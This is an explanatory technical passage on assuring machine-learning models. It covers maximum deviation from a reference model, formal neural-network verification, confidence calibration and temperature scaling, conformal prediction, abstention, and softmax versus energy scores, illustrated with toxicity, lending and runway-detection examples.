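Here f is the model under assessment, f₀ is the reference model, and D measures how far apart two outputs are. C is the certification set, which contains every input the assessor wants the result to cover. The maximum deviation is the largest value of D between the outputs of f and f₀ for any input in C, and the input that produces it is the maximising input.

The simplest reference is a constant, such as the average prediction. Wei and colleagues suggest three better sources. Some fields already have trusted formulas, such as credit scores in lending and the CHADS₂ score for the risk of stroke. In others, experts can check a simple model trained on data. Engineers in semiconductor factories, for example, accept a decision tree only if the pressures, gas flows and temperatures it uses make sense for the process. A model with a long record of testing and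 use can also be the reference. A manufacturer updating the model in an approved medical device may have to show FDA that the new version is substantially equivalent to the old one, and a small maximum deviation would support that claim.

For a classifier, D should compare scores rather than final labels, since labels can only be the same or different. A common choice is the absolute difference between two predicted probabilities. The deviation should never shrink as the outputs move further apart, but it doesn't have to treat both directions equally. If missing a toxic chemical is worse than a false alarm, the assessor can give more weight to predictions that are too low. For models that may decline to answer, Wei and colleagues propose giving a refusal an intermediate deviation, smaller than that of a bad answer.

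The certification set should include every input the model might receive, however unlikely. Wei and colleagues give the example of a patient with a body temperature of 27°C, which is rare but possible. The set can also extend beyond the training data. For example, a hospital may want to know how badly a model trained on men could perform on women.

With a small table of features, C can be every possible combination of values. This doesn't work for images, because nearly every combination of pixel values is meaningless static. The assessor can instead take a collection of real examples and let C include every input within a chosen distance r of any of them. If r is zero, C is the collection itself. As r grows, C may include impossible inputs, such as a chemical with a benzene ring but no carbon atoms, which can inflate the maximum deviation.

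Wei and colleagues warn against treating the maximum deviation as a score to minimise when choosing between models. Two models may differ because the new one has learned something useful. Someone has to examine the input where the deviation is largest to find out whether that is the case.

### A worked example

Suppose a reference model predicts toxicity from a single chemical descriptor. It outputs 0.1 when the descriptor is below 3 and 0.6 otherwise. A new model outputs 0.2 when the descriptor is below 4 and 0.9 otherwise.

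| Descriptor value | Reference model | New model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 3 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| From 3 to just under 4 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 4 and above | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.3 |

The maximum deviation is 0.4. It occurs for chemicals with values from 3 to 4, so the assessor should examine those. If the regulator treats anything above 0.5 as toxic, the reference classifies these chemicals as toxic and the new model classifies them as harmless. For values above 4, the difference is still 0.3, but it matters much less because both models classify those chemicals as toxic.

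An ordinary comparison on test data could easily miss this. If 490 of 500 test chemicals have values below 3 and the other 10 have values between 3 and 4, the average difference is 0.106, barely more than the 0.1 found below 3. If no test chemical falls between 3 and 4, the largest difference in the test data can't exceed 0.3.

The assessor can now ask a toxicologist what laboratory studies show for chemicals in this range. If the chemicals are harmless, the new model has corrected a fault in the reference. If they are toxic, the new model would classify dangerous chemicals as safe.

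### Computing it for trees and additive models

Both models in the example are decision trees with one split and two leaves. A leaf is a region of inputs that all receive the same output. To find the maximum deviation, a program pairs every leaf of one tree with every leaf of the other, discards pairs that don't overlap inside C, and compares the outputs of the rest. The example has four pairs, but no chemical can have a value both below 3 and above 4, so three remain. For trees with 50 and 8 leaves, the program needs at most 400 comparisons to get an exact answer, even if there are infinitely many possible inputs.

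An additive model gives each feature its own function and adds up the results:

f(x) = g⁻¹(f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f_d(x_d))

The function g⁻¹ converts the total into the final output, such as a probability, and always rises with the total. If the reference is a tree, its output is constant within each leaf. The deviation within a leaf must therefore be largest where the additive model's total is highest or lowest, so a program only has to find those two extremes in each leaf.

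Suppose the reference predicts 0.6 in one leaf. In that leaf, fat solubility contributes between −1 and 2 to the new model's total, and size between −2 and 1. If the two features can vary independently, the total ranges from −3 to 3. The usual conversion, 1/(1 + e^−total), turns these limits into probabilities of 0.05 and 0.95, so the deviation is 0.55 at the low end and 0.35 at the high end. A model with 20 features, each with 10 possible values, has 10²⁰ combinations of inputs, but the program needs to look up only 200 contributions.

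Finding the largest deviation is harder for tree ensembles, such as random forests, than for a single tree because they combine the outputs of many trees. Each input falls into one leaf of every tree, so a program has to consider sets of overlapping leaves, one from each tree. Ten trees with 50 leaves each have nearly 10¹⁷ possible sets, before the program excludes those whose leaves don't overlap.

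Wei and colleagues' algorithm builds these sets one leaf at a time. For each tree it hasn't reached yet, it takes the leaf that would increase the deviation most among those compatible with the leaves chosen so far. This gives an upper bound on the deviation of any complete set containing the chosen leaves. If the bound is lower than the deviation of a complete set already found, the algorithm stops extending the partial set. Stopping the algorithm early still gives a range that contains the true maximum. The researchers allowed two hours per calculation. On census data, the upper bound was tight enough to show that the maximum deviation fell as they added trees to a forest. They suggest that averaging over more trees may make the model smoother.

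### What the deviations revealed

Wei and colleagues tried the method on a standard task of predicting from US census records whether a person earns more than $50,000. They compared a reference decision tree, which had eight leaves and an accuracy of 85.0%, with an explainable boosting machine, an additive model that learns a separate curve for each feature. As they enlarged the certification set, the inputs where the two models differed most settled on capital losses between $1,598 and $1,759. The boosting machine's curve had an odd dip in that range, which lowered the predicted chance of a high income. People who report capital losses to offset gains usually have high incomes, so the dip was probably an artefact of training. The search found it without anyone having to study all the curves.

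The mortgage example used US applications from 2018. Lenders had approved nearly 93% of them, so the researchers measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracy on approved applications and the accuracy on rejected ones. An eight-leaf reference tree scored 70.9%, and the best boosting machines scored about 72%.

The boosting machine's prediction exceeded the tree's by the most for applicants who had debt payments above 52% of income but had requested preapproval. The tree predicted a low chance of approval because of the debt, while the boosting machine gave a lot of weight to the preapproval request. Wei and colleagues suggest that an expert might prefer the tree's prediction and keep rejecting these risky applications.

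The largest difference in the other direction was for an applicant with an income of at most $28,500, a debt ratio of 52%, and a loan at least as large as the value of the $120,000 property. The reference tree gave everyone in this applicant's leaf a 65.2% chance of approval, but the boosting machine gave some of them, including this applicant, a much lower chance. The boosting machine's prediction seems more sensible, so here the assessor would have reason to improve the reference.

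The researchers themselves decided what an expert might conclude, and no lender acted on the results. The cases show that the method can find disagreements worth discussing, but not how often it would improve a real decision. They also support looking beyond test data, because the maximum deviation for logistic regression and the additive models on the mortgage data was larger once the certification set extended beyond the test examples.

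### Why deep networks are harder

A deep network has no short list of leaves to check, and its features interact, so a program can't find the largest deviation by treating each feature separately. A network whose units replace negative sums with zero divides its inputs into regions where it behaves like a linear model. Each unit can be on or off, so 300 units have about 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations of states. Many of these never occur, but usually far too many remain to check individually.

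The assessor can always run both models on many inputs and search for large differences. The largest difference found is a lower bound on the maximum deviation, because the search may have missed a worse input. For example, if a descriptor ranges from 0 to 10 and the models' outputs differ greatly only in an interval 0.01 wide, a thousand random trials have a 37% chance of missing it. The problem gets much worse with more features. If there are ten, and the bad region covers a tenth of each feature's range, only one random input in ten billion lands in it. Searches that move towards larger differences do better than random trials, but they can stop at a small peak and miss a higher one elsewhere.

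Wei and colleagues derive guarantees for such searches by assuming a limit on how fast the outputs can change. If both models consist of a small number of smooth pieces, π in total after overlapping them, the shortfall after q trials is at most proportional to

(π/q)^(1/(d+2))

for d features, under the simplest smoothness assumption. With ten features, halving this bound takes 4,096 times as many trials. The guarantees for opaque models can be much weaker.

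Comparing the reference with a simple model that explains the network limits the network's own deviation only if the simple model is known to stay close to the network. The network's maximum deviation can't exceed the sum of two numbers: the largest difference between the network and the simple model, and the largest difference between the simple model and the reference. The second is easy to compute, but computing the first means finding the network's largest deviation from another model, which is the original problem. Wei and colleagues knew of no explanation method that guarantees a limit on it.

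### Proving a limit

Formal verification can provide an upper bound on the largest deviation. A verifier is a program that tries to prove that a property of a network holds for every input in a given set, by ruling out any counterexample, which is an input in the set that violates the property. If a search finds an input with a deviation of 0.38 and a verifier proves that no input in the set has a deviation above 0.45, the largest deviation is between 0.38 and 0.45.

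Most leading verifiers use bound propagation, which starts with a range for each input and calculates a range for each unit, layer by layer. For example, a tiny toxicity predictor might compute max(0, 2s − 3z + 0.1), with solubility s between 0.4 and 0.6 and size z between 0.1 and 0.3. Then 2s lies between 0.8 and 1.2, and −3z lies between −0.9 and −0.3. Adding these ranges and the 0.1 gives a range from 0 to 1. This short calculation proves that the output never exceeds 1 for any of the infinitely many inputs in these ranges.

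Simple ranges get looser as the verifier moves through the network. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, show why with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, that each range from −1 to 1. One unit computes x₁ + x₂ and another computes x₁ − x₂, so both range from −2 to 2. If a third unit adds their outputs, simple interval arithmetic gives a range from −4 to 4. But x₂ cancels out, so the sum is 2x₁, which only ranges from −2 to 2. Better methods avoid this error by tracking how each unit depends on the original inputs. When Vorobyov and Ilyushin used simple ranges for parts of a six-layer network, one bound moved by 792 compared with the better method, which left it valid but probably useless.

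Even the better methods have to approximate the point where a unit switches off. If a unit's sum lies between −1 and 1, its output is zero for negative sums and equal to the sum for positive ones. The verifier bounds this bent line from above with a straight line that rises from 0 at −1 to 1 at 1. When the sum is 0, the real output is also 0, but the straight line allows outputs up to 0.5. These errors accumulate through the layers, and the final range may be too wide to settle the question.

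Branch-and-bound removes the error by splitting the problem into two branches, one assuming that the sum is negative and the other that it is positive. In each branch, the unit's behaviour is exactly a straight line. The verifier recalculates the bounds in both, closes any branch where they prove the property, and splits another unit in the remaining branches. Given enough time, it will either prove the property or find a counterexample. But each split can double the number of branches, and the problem is NP-complete, so no known method avoids explosive growth in the worst case. In practice, a verifier often runs out of time and returns no answer.

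### From collision avoidance to larger networks

The classic test for verifiers is ACAS Xu, a set of 45 small networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each has 300 units and takes five numbers describing the situation. Experts could write meaningful rules for these inputs. For example, the network must not output "clear of conflict" if another aircraft is directly ahead and approaching.

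Researchers originally checked ten properties, some on all 45 networks and some on only one, which gives 186 problems. Ladner and colleagues report that the original run times ranged from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. In the 2026 competition, with a limit of 116 seconds per problem, three tools solved all 186. They proved that the property held in 139 problems and found counterexamples in the other 47.

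The competition grew between 2025 and 2026. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that 8 teams took part on 25 sets of problems. In 2026 there were 13 tools and 30 sets. The table gives some of the 2026 results, where a problem counts as solved if the tool either proved the property or found a counterexample.

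| Network | Parameters | Requirement | Solved by the best tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Rules on turn advice | 186 of 186 |
| Aircraft taxiing controller | 203,000 | Stay within a margin of a linear model | 60 of 60 |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | Keep the same label when some or all pixels change slightly | 18 of 18 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | Keep the same label when any pixel value changes by up to 1/255 | 123 of 200 |

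The figure for the transformers excludes a tool called ACT, which reported proofs for all 200 problems. The team that proposed this set, which also develops the winning verifier, had removed most of the problems with known counterexamples, so the set may not reveal when a tool reports proofs too readily. ACT also gave ten wrong or unsupported answers on other problems.

The number of parameters isn't the only obstacle. The transformers are about 2,000 times smaller than VGG16, but they contain operations that are harder to bound, and the team that proposed the set had also removed the easiest problems. Memory is also a limit. Vorobyov and Ilyushin calculate that a single layer with 4,096 inputs and 262,144 units needs about 4 gigabytes for its weights, before the verifier stores any bounds. They spread the weights over two graphics processors and obtained identical bounds with 34% to 39%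 less peak memory on each.

For a safety assessment, the size of the input set is a more serious limit. One set of problems involved movements of an indoor robot's camera as small as a hundredth of a millimetre. The best tools solved 99 of these 100 problems, but a landing aircraft travels through an approach cone several kilometres long. Mohseni and colleagues judged complete verification over a whole operational design domain infeasible for images and video, though not for simple models with a few sensor readings. The 2026 results don't overturn that judgement, because the image proofs still cover only small neighbourhoods of particular pictures.

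Developers can train networks to be easier to verify, but this makes them less accurate. Ladner and colleagues describe a network trained to withstand changes of up to 2/255 in every pixel value. It classified 83.5% of test images correctly, and for 66.0% a verifier could also prove that no such change would alter the answer. For a similar network trained to withstand changes of up to 8/255, the figures were 57.2% and 35.5%.

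### Comparing two networks, and the limits of a proof

In 2022, Wei and colleagues left verifying a network against a reference model to future work. Existing tools checked one network at a time, which amounts to using a constant as the reference. The taxiing problems in the table partly fill this gap by requiring the network's output to stay within a margin of a linear model's. Nine tools solved all 60 problems, proving 59 properties and finding one violation.

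The engineers made this possible by reducing the camera image to four numbers: the aircraft's position, its heading, and two numbers that represent changes in the surroundings. A second network generates an image from these numbers, which the controller uses to steer. The proofs therefore cover only images that the generator can produce, and real photographs may differ from them.

They also had to add extra layers to the network, because the competition's standard language couldn't express a requirement that depended on both input and output. It couldn't refer to two networks either. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) defines a new version of the language that can describe several networks, several uses of the same network, and the values of hidden layers. An engineer can now state directly that a new network must stay within 0.1 of an approved one for every input in C, although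 a tool may still be unable to prove this for a large network.

Text raises another difficulty because a verifier works with numbers rather than meanings. One set of problems used small networks that classify sentences, including requests for medical advice. The researchers reworded each sentence, converted the versions into lists of 30 numbers, and, treating the lists as points, defined a box around them. The network had to give every point in the box the same label. The best tools solved all 1,080 problems and found violations in 662. But a violating point may not correspond to any sentence a person could write, and a new rewording may fall outside the box.

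Verifiers also have bugs. In the 2026 competition, the tool NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94 wrong or unsupported answers in the main track, and the winner gave one. The runner-up, which its developers wrote largely with an AI coding tool, had no recorded errors. An assessor can easily check a counterexample by running the network on it, but a claim that none exists is harder to check. The organisers hope eventually to require tools to produce proofs that other software can confirm. Many verification methods also assume exact arithmetic, but computers round, so an output very close to a limit may end up on the wrong side of it.

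### When the reference model is wrong

The maximum deviation measures disagreement rather than error. Two models trained on the same chest X-rays may both rely on the same hospital marker, and the deviation between them could be tiny while both are wrong about patients from a new hospital. For any input, the new model's error is at most the deviation plus the reference's own error:

|f(x) − Ω(x)| ≤ |f(x) − f₀(x)| + |f₀(x) − Ω(x)|

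Ω(x) is again the correct answer. If the reference can be wrong by up to 0.3, a maximum deviation of 0.05 guarantees only that the new model's error is at most 0.35. A small deviation is good evidence of safety only where there is good evidence that the reference is safe.

This also matters for repeated updates. If each version of a medical model may differ from the previous one by up to 0.05, the sixth update could differ from the original by 0.3, even though every update stayed within the limit. The assessor should therefore compare each version with both the previous one and the last fully tested one.

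Wei and colleagues note that a developer could deliberately choose a reference that hides a model's problems, and recommend transparent documentation to prevent this. They also suggest that using more than one reference may help. The extra reference will help most if it comes from different data or a different method. For a toxicity network, rules written by toxicologists would be a better second reference than another network trained on the same chemicals.

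Many tasks have no trustworthy reference for every input, but may have one for particular situations. Wei and colleagues point out that general rules for driving might be difficult to write, but that the rule for a car with an obstacle in front of it is simply to stop or turn. Similarly, on a test flight of the runway detector with accurate positioning equipment, engineers can calculate from geometry where the runway should appear in each image. That calculation uses none of the network's training data, so it is unlikely to share the network's mistakes.

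## How much confidence a single output deserves

A maximum deviation or a proof covers a whole set of inputs, but the person relying on a model usually has one output and no way to check it in time. *Trust me if you can* (Lenhof, Eckhart and colleagues, 2024) reviews 36 papers on models that predict how cancer cells respond to drugs. It defines reliability as the degree of trust a user can have in the prediction for a single new case. Most or all of the papers reported average performance, but only two addressed reliability.

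Many models, including the runway detector, attach a confidence score to each output. An assessor has to know how the model calculates this score to judge how far to trust it.

### From raw scores to a confidence

The last layer of a classifier produces one raw score, called a logit, for each class. The softmax function turns these scores into positive numbers that add up to one:

p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

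Here z_k is the score for class k. Suppose a traffic-sign classifier gives an image a score of 4 for "stop", 2 for "give way" and 1 for "no entry". The exponentials are 54.6, 7.4 and 2.7, so the softmax values are 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. The classifier outputs "stop", and its confidence is the largest softmax value, 0.84.

If all three scores double, the answer is still "stop", but the confidence rises from 0.84 to 0.98. Training encourages this growth because it usually minimises the negative logarithm of the probability given to the right class, which is 0.17 when that probability is 0.84 and 0.02 when it is 0.98. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) explain in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* that a network that already classifies nearly all its training examples correctly can reduce this quantity further by raising its confidence. Its confidence may then be too high on new examples,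 some of which it gets wrong.

Softmax also divides the full probability among the listed classes, so if the camera photographs an advertising poster, the probabilities of the three sign classes still add up to one.

Object detectors have an additional problem because their confidence scores do not measure whether the edges of the box are in the right place. *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (Zouzou, Andéol and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector's confidence as the product of a score for whether the box contains an object and the probability of the object's class. In Dario and colleagues' test, 86.9% of the boxes above the 0.695 cut-off overlapped the true runway closely enough, but the detector still made an error on about 20% of the images. Some of those images were outside the ODD, but the confidence cut-off did not remove them.

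### Measuring calibration

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Formally, for every confidence level p,

P(answer is right | confidence = p) = p

Of 100 answers with a confidence of 0.8, about 80 should be right. The model is overconfident if fewer are right and underconfident if more are.

To measure this, engineers sort test outputs into bins by confidence and compare each bin's average confidence with its accuracy. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of outputs in each bin:

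ECE = Σ_m (n_m / n) · |accuracy_m − confidence_m|

Suppose a toxicity classifier produces 100 outputs with a confidence of 0.95, of which 85 are correct, and 100 with a confidence of 0.70, of which 66 are correct. Confidence exceeds accuracy by 0.10 in the first bin and by 0.04 in the second. Each bin holds half of the outputs, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.04 = 0.07.

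This average understates the gap for a user who accepts only the outputs at 0.95, and who therefore expects 5 errors in 100 but gets 15. For high-risk uses, Guo and colleagues suggest the maximum calibration error, the largest gap in any bin, which is 0.10 here. With only 100 outputs in a bin, an accuracy of 66% has a standard error of nearly 5 percentage points, so the gap of 0.04 may be due to chance.

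A low ECE doesn't make the confidence useful. The classifier got 151 of the 200 answers right, so a confidence of 0.755 on every answer would have given an ECE of zero, but nobody could have used it to pick out the doubtful ones. The Brier score reflects both miscalibration and failure to separate right answers from wrong ones. It is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better. The original outputs score 0.182 and the constant 0.755 scores 0.185, so overconfidence has cancelled most of the benefit of separating the two groups.

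A model can also be well calibrated overall but poorly calibrated for particular kinds of case. Suppose the classifier gives 100 chemicals a confidence of 0.90 and gets 90 right. Half belong to a well-studied family, and it gets all 50 of those right but only 40 of the others. It is perfectly calibrated across all 100 chemicals, but a regulator with a chemical from the second group should expect an accuracy of 80%. The assessor should therefore ask for calibration results on cases similar to the one at hand, where there are enough of them.

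### Temperature scaling

The simplest correction divides every raw score by the same number, the temperature T, before applying softmax:

p_k = exp(z_k / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

A temperature T above 1 brings the softmax values closer together and lowers the confidence, while one below 1 raises it. With T = 2, the "stop" answer's confidence falls from 0.84 to 0.63. Engineers choose the temperature that best fits the right answers on held-out data. Dividing the scores by T doesn't change which one is largest, so the model's answers and accuracy stay the same.

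In the toxicity example, which has two classes, a temperature of 1.7 lowers a confidence of 0.95 to 0.85 and a confidence of 0.70 to 0.62. This reduces the ECE on those 200 outputs from 0.07 to about 0.02.

Guo and colleagues tested the method on what were then modern networks, most of them overconfident. For a 110-layer network that sorted small photographs into 100 classes, temperature scaling cut the ECE from 16.5% to 1.3%. A more flexible correction, which adjusts the scores with a matrix, raised the ECE to 25.5% because it fitted the held-out data too closely.

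### How newer models compare

*Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) reports that, in research since 2017, more accurate neural networks were generally better calibrated and easier to correct, although calibration on shifted data remains difficult. This research includes *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021), which examined newer families of image classifier. These findings do not support the common reading of the 2017 results, that neural networks are always overconfident.

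Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) found in *Beyond Overconfidence* that several recent image classifiers were underconfident on ordinary photographs. One of them, ConvNeXt, had an accuracy of 86.2% and an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.094. An older vision transformer was less accurate, at 81.8%, but had a lower ECE of 0.038. Temperature scaling reduced the ECE to 0.016 for ConvNeXt and 0.021 for the transformer, which left the newer model slightly better calibrated.

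Underconfidence gave the newer models some protection on harder images. When Hekler and colleagues added noise, blur or fog, accuracy fell faster than confidence, so the gap between them narrowed. Temperature scaling tuned on ordinary photographs removes this protection. For the EVA model, expected calibration error was 0.018 higher with scaling than without it at the fourth of five levels of image damage, and 0.034 higher at the fifth. The protection may not carry over to other tasks. When the researchers retrained models to classify skin lesions, damaging the images increased both classification error and calibration error. Calibration results from everyday photographs are therefore weak evidence about a medical model.

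Language models can state their confidence in words, but these statements are generated text and need not match any softmax value. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) asked 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions and requested a probability with each answer. Guessing among the four options and always stating 25% would give a Brier score of 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, but five models did worse than the guessing baseline, and the worst scored 0.367. *ConfidenceBench* stresses that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated. The evidence for this is weak for the top two, whose Brier scores are equal to three decimal places, but the five poor scores show that reasonable accuracy can come with badly misleading confidence.

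Anyone who plans to accept only the most confident answers needs a model that is well calibrated at high confidence. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) warns that a high-confidence cut-off would be unsafe for most of the models it discusses. GPT-5.2 was an exception, with a gap of 0.008 between confidence and accuracy at the highest confidence level. The gap for Gemini 3.1 was 0.12.

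### Noise and lack of data

A confidence of 0.5 can have two different causes. Laboratory tests of the same chemical may disagree, so that even a perfect model could not predict the next result. Researchers call this aleatoric uncertainty, and more examples of the same kind will not reduce it. Alternatively, the training data may contain too few similar chemicals to establish the right prediction. This is epistemic uncertainty, and more data can reduce it, so collecting more examples is worthwhile only in this second case.

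An ensemble can help to separate the two. The developer trains several networks on the same task, usually from different random starting values, and compares their outputs. Where the data settle the answer, the networks should agree. Where the data are sparse, they are more likely to differ. If p_i is the probability of toxicity from network i and p̄ is the average, the total uncertainty splits exactly into two parts:

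p̄(1 − p̄) = average of p_i(1 − p_i) + variance of p_i

The first term on the right estimates the noise, and the second measures the disagreement. The table shows this calculation for five networks and two chemicals.

| Outputs of the five networks | Average | Noise part | Disagreement part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50, 0.50, 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.250 | 0 |
| 0.05, 0.10, 0.50, 0.90, 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.105 | 0.145 |

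A single network that output 0.5 for both chemicals would have hidden this difference.

Monte Carlo dropout requires less training because it obtains several predictions from one network. Dropout is a training technique that switches off randomly chosen units at each step. Engineers normally turn it off once training ends, but in Monte Carlo dropout they leave it on. For each answer, they run the same input perhaps 30 times with different units missing and measure how much the outputs vary. Zouzou and colleagues point out that the computation both methods require is a problem for systems that must respond in real time, and that neither method comes with a statistical guarantee.

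Agreement among the networks in an ensemble is also weaker evidence than it may seem. Lenhof and colleagues divide epistemic uncertainty into uncertainty about a model's parameters and uncertainty about whether the developer chose a suitable type of model. An ensemble of similar networks mainly reveals the first. The networks can also share a shortcut, such as the hospital marker, and agree on a wrong answer.

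Repeated runs can at least expose instability. In *Frontier vision–language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked 19 models whether portraits were real photographs. The models judged the images in six passes, with different labelled examples in the instructions, and changed their answer at least once on about a quarter of the images. Some of these changes were random, and the rest came from the examples. A user who saw only one pass would not know which answers were unstable.

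A network can also learn to predict the size of its own error. In *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025), a network locates the corners of a runway and estimates the uncertainty of each position. These estimates were slightly overconfident on normal images. The system checks whether the predicted corners fit the known geometry of the runway, given those uncertainties. A poor fit reveals a faulty prediction even when the true positions of the corners in the image are unknown. Like the geometric reference for test flights, this check uses information from outside the network.

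### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces a single answer with a range or set of answers, and guarantees how often it will contain the truth. It works with any model and does not require retraining. The split version uses calibration cases, which are examples with known answers that the developer did not use in training. With 99 calibration cases and an error target of 10%, the steps are:

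1. Run the finished model on all 99 cases.
2. Give each case a score that is larger when the prediction is worse, such as the absolute difference between the predicted and measured toxicity.
3. Sort the scores and take the 90th smallest as the cut-off. In general, the position is (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, for n cases and an error target of α. Here that is 100 × 0.9 = 90.
4. For a new chemical, report every value whose score would be no larger than the cut-off.

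If the 90th smallest error is 0.8 and the model predicts a toxicity of 2.1 for a new chemical, the range is 1.3 to 2.9.

For a classifier, the score can be one minus the probability the model assigns to the right class. With a cut-off of 0.7, the set includes every class with a probability of at least 0.3. An output of 0.9 for "toxic" and 0.1 for "harmless" gives the set "toxic". An output of 0.6 and 0.4 gives both classes, which means the model cannot separate them at the required error rate.

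The proof is short. The new case has a score too, although nobody knows it yet. If the new case comes from the same source as the other 99, its score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 among all the scores (ignoring ties). It is no larger than the cut-off if its rank is 90 or below, which has a probability of 90%. The guarantee is therefore

P(true answer lies in the reported set) ≥ 1 − α

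The proof requires the data to be exchangeable, meaning that the calibration cases and the new case would be equally probable in any order. Independent draws from one source meet this requirement. The guarantee holds even if the model is poor, though the ranges will then be wide.

The 90% probability is an average over new cases and possible calibration sets, so it may not hold for a particular case. If 80% of chemicals are easy and their ranges always contain the truth, the ranges for the other 20% could be wrong half the time and the total would still be 90%. The true success rate also depends on which cases happen to be in the calibration set. With 99 cases, the rate for the resulting cut-off typically differs from 90% by about 3 percentage points in either direction.

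A change in the data can break the guarantee. Suppose a detector's errors on clear days are spread evenly between 0 and 10 pixels, so a cut-off of about 9 pixels covers 90% of them. If fog doubles every error, they range from 0 to 20 pixels, and only 45% are below the cut-off. The system would still report ranges of the same width with a nominal success rate of 90%, so the user needs a separate way to detect that the images have changed.

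Zouzou and colleagues applied the method to runway detectors. Later steps in the landing system need the whole runway, so the predicted box must enclose it completely. For each side, the researchers measured how far the true edge lay outside the predicted one, then used a cut-off from these measurements to decide how far to move that side outwards. To keep the total chance of error to at most 30%, they allowed each of the four sides 7.5%.

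The enlarged boxes enclosed the whole runway in 73.9% to 77.1% of cases, depending on the detector and on whether the margin was fixed or proportional to the size of the box. This met the 70% target and required moving each side by an average of 7 to 12 pixels. The original detectors had scored above 96 out of 100 on a standard measure of overlap. On a stricter version that also required the box to contain the entire runway, they scored about 1, while the enlarged boxes scored between 53 and 57.

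The method corrected a real weakness, but about a quarter of the boxes still cut off part of the runway. A landing system would need a much lower error target. For a total error rate of 1%, each side of the box could have an error rate of only 0.25%, which requires at least 399 calibration boxes. With exactly 399, the largest error in the set would determine how far the boxes are enlarged, and they might be too big to be useful. The guarantee applies only to runways that the detector finds, since there is no box to enlarge when it misses one. Zouzou and colleagues state that calibration and operating conditions must match, but report no test in which they differed.

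### Declining to answer

A system that can abstain doesn't have to turn every output into an answer. Guo and colleagues give the example of a car that relies more on its other sensors for braking when its network can't confidently predict whether there is an obstruction. Abstaining is only safe if the system has a fallback like this.

The cut-off depends on how much worse an error is than abstaining. If p is the probability that the answer is right, answering is worthwhile when (1 − p) times the loss from an error is less than the loss from abstaining. Suppose a wrong runway position is 1,000 times as bad as handing the landing to a pilot. The system should then answer only when p is above 0.999. To support that figure with tests, a developer would need about 3,000 independent outputs at that confidence with no errors.

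A risk-coverage curve plots the error rate among the cases a model answers (risk) against the share of cases it answers (coverage) as the confidence cut-off changes. (Researchers also use "coverage" for how often a conformal set contains the truth.) The toxicity classifier with 200 outputs has a risk of 24.5% if it answers everything. With a cut-off of 0.95, its coverage falls to 50% and its risk to 15%. Temperature scaling would not change this curve, because with two classes it never changes the order of the confidences. An overconfident model can therefore still be good at choosing which cases to decline.

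An experiment on mathematical problems shows the difference between these two abilities unusually clearly. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to choose open problems that it had at least a 50% chance of solving, and to forecast its success on each. The forecasts for the 87 valid problems averaged 61.7%, but the model solved only nine, or 10.3%. Even so, a solved problem had a 71% chance of having a higher forecast than an unsolved one. Grouping the results by forecast gives a rough risk-coverage curve.

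| Lowest forecast accepted | Problems | Coverage | Solved | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 9 | 10% | 3 | 67% |
| 0.70 | 26 | 30% | 6 | 77% |
| 0.60 | 45 | 52% | 7 | 84% |
| 0.50 | 87 | 100% | 9 | 90% |

The forecasts would help a mathematician decide which problems to try first, but no cut-off in the table is nearly accurate enough for a decision that needs a low error rate. The model made these forecasts before it attempted the problems, so they don't measure its confidence in a finished answer. Nine successes are also too few to estimate rates precisely.

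### Softmax or energy

Besides softmax confidence, a monitor can use the energy score, which keeps information about the overall size of the raw scores:

E = −log Σ_k exp(z_k)

Low energy means at least one raw score is high, and the monitor accepts outputs whose energy is below a cut-off. Adding 10 to every score leaves the softmax values unchanged but lowers the energy by 10, so softmax and energy can rank the same outputs in opposite orders.

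| Raw scores | Softmax confidence | Energy |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 10, 1 | 0.50 | −10.7 |
| 4, 2, 1 | 0.84 | −4.2 |
| 1, −3, −4 | 0.98 | −1.0 |

The first output is a tie between two classes. Softmax flags it as doubtful, but its energy score is the best of the three. The last output has weak scores for every class, as might happen with an unfamiliar object, and only the energy score flags it. Energy therefore seems better suited to detecting unfamiliar inputs, and softmax to detecting confusion between known classes.

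Dario and colleagues list both among the available monitoring methods without comparing them. Research on correcting confidence gives some indirect evidence about whether more elaborate methods are worth using. Hekler and colleagues found that two flexible corrections beat temperature scaling on everyday photographs, but temperature scaling and a close variant were the most reliable on four sets of medical images. A softmax cut-off is a sensible starting point, and a developer who proposes something more complicated should show that it lowers the risk at the same coverage. This is easy to check for the energy score, because it uses the same raw scores as softmax and the developer can draw both risk-coverage curves from one set of test outputs.

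## Detecting unfamiliar inputs and gradual change in the data

A conformal range can stay just as narrow when fog makes a runway detector less accurate, so the user needs another way to detect a change in conditions. An engineer can look for such changes in the inputs without knowing the correct outputs. Some checks examine each input as it arrives and reject unfamiliar ones. Others monitor the whole stream and raise an alarm when the mix of inputs changes, even if each input looks ordinary.

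### Kinds of shift and their causes

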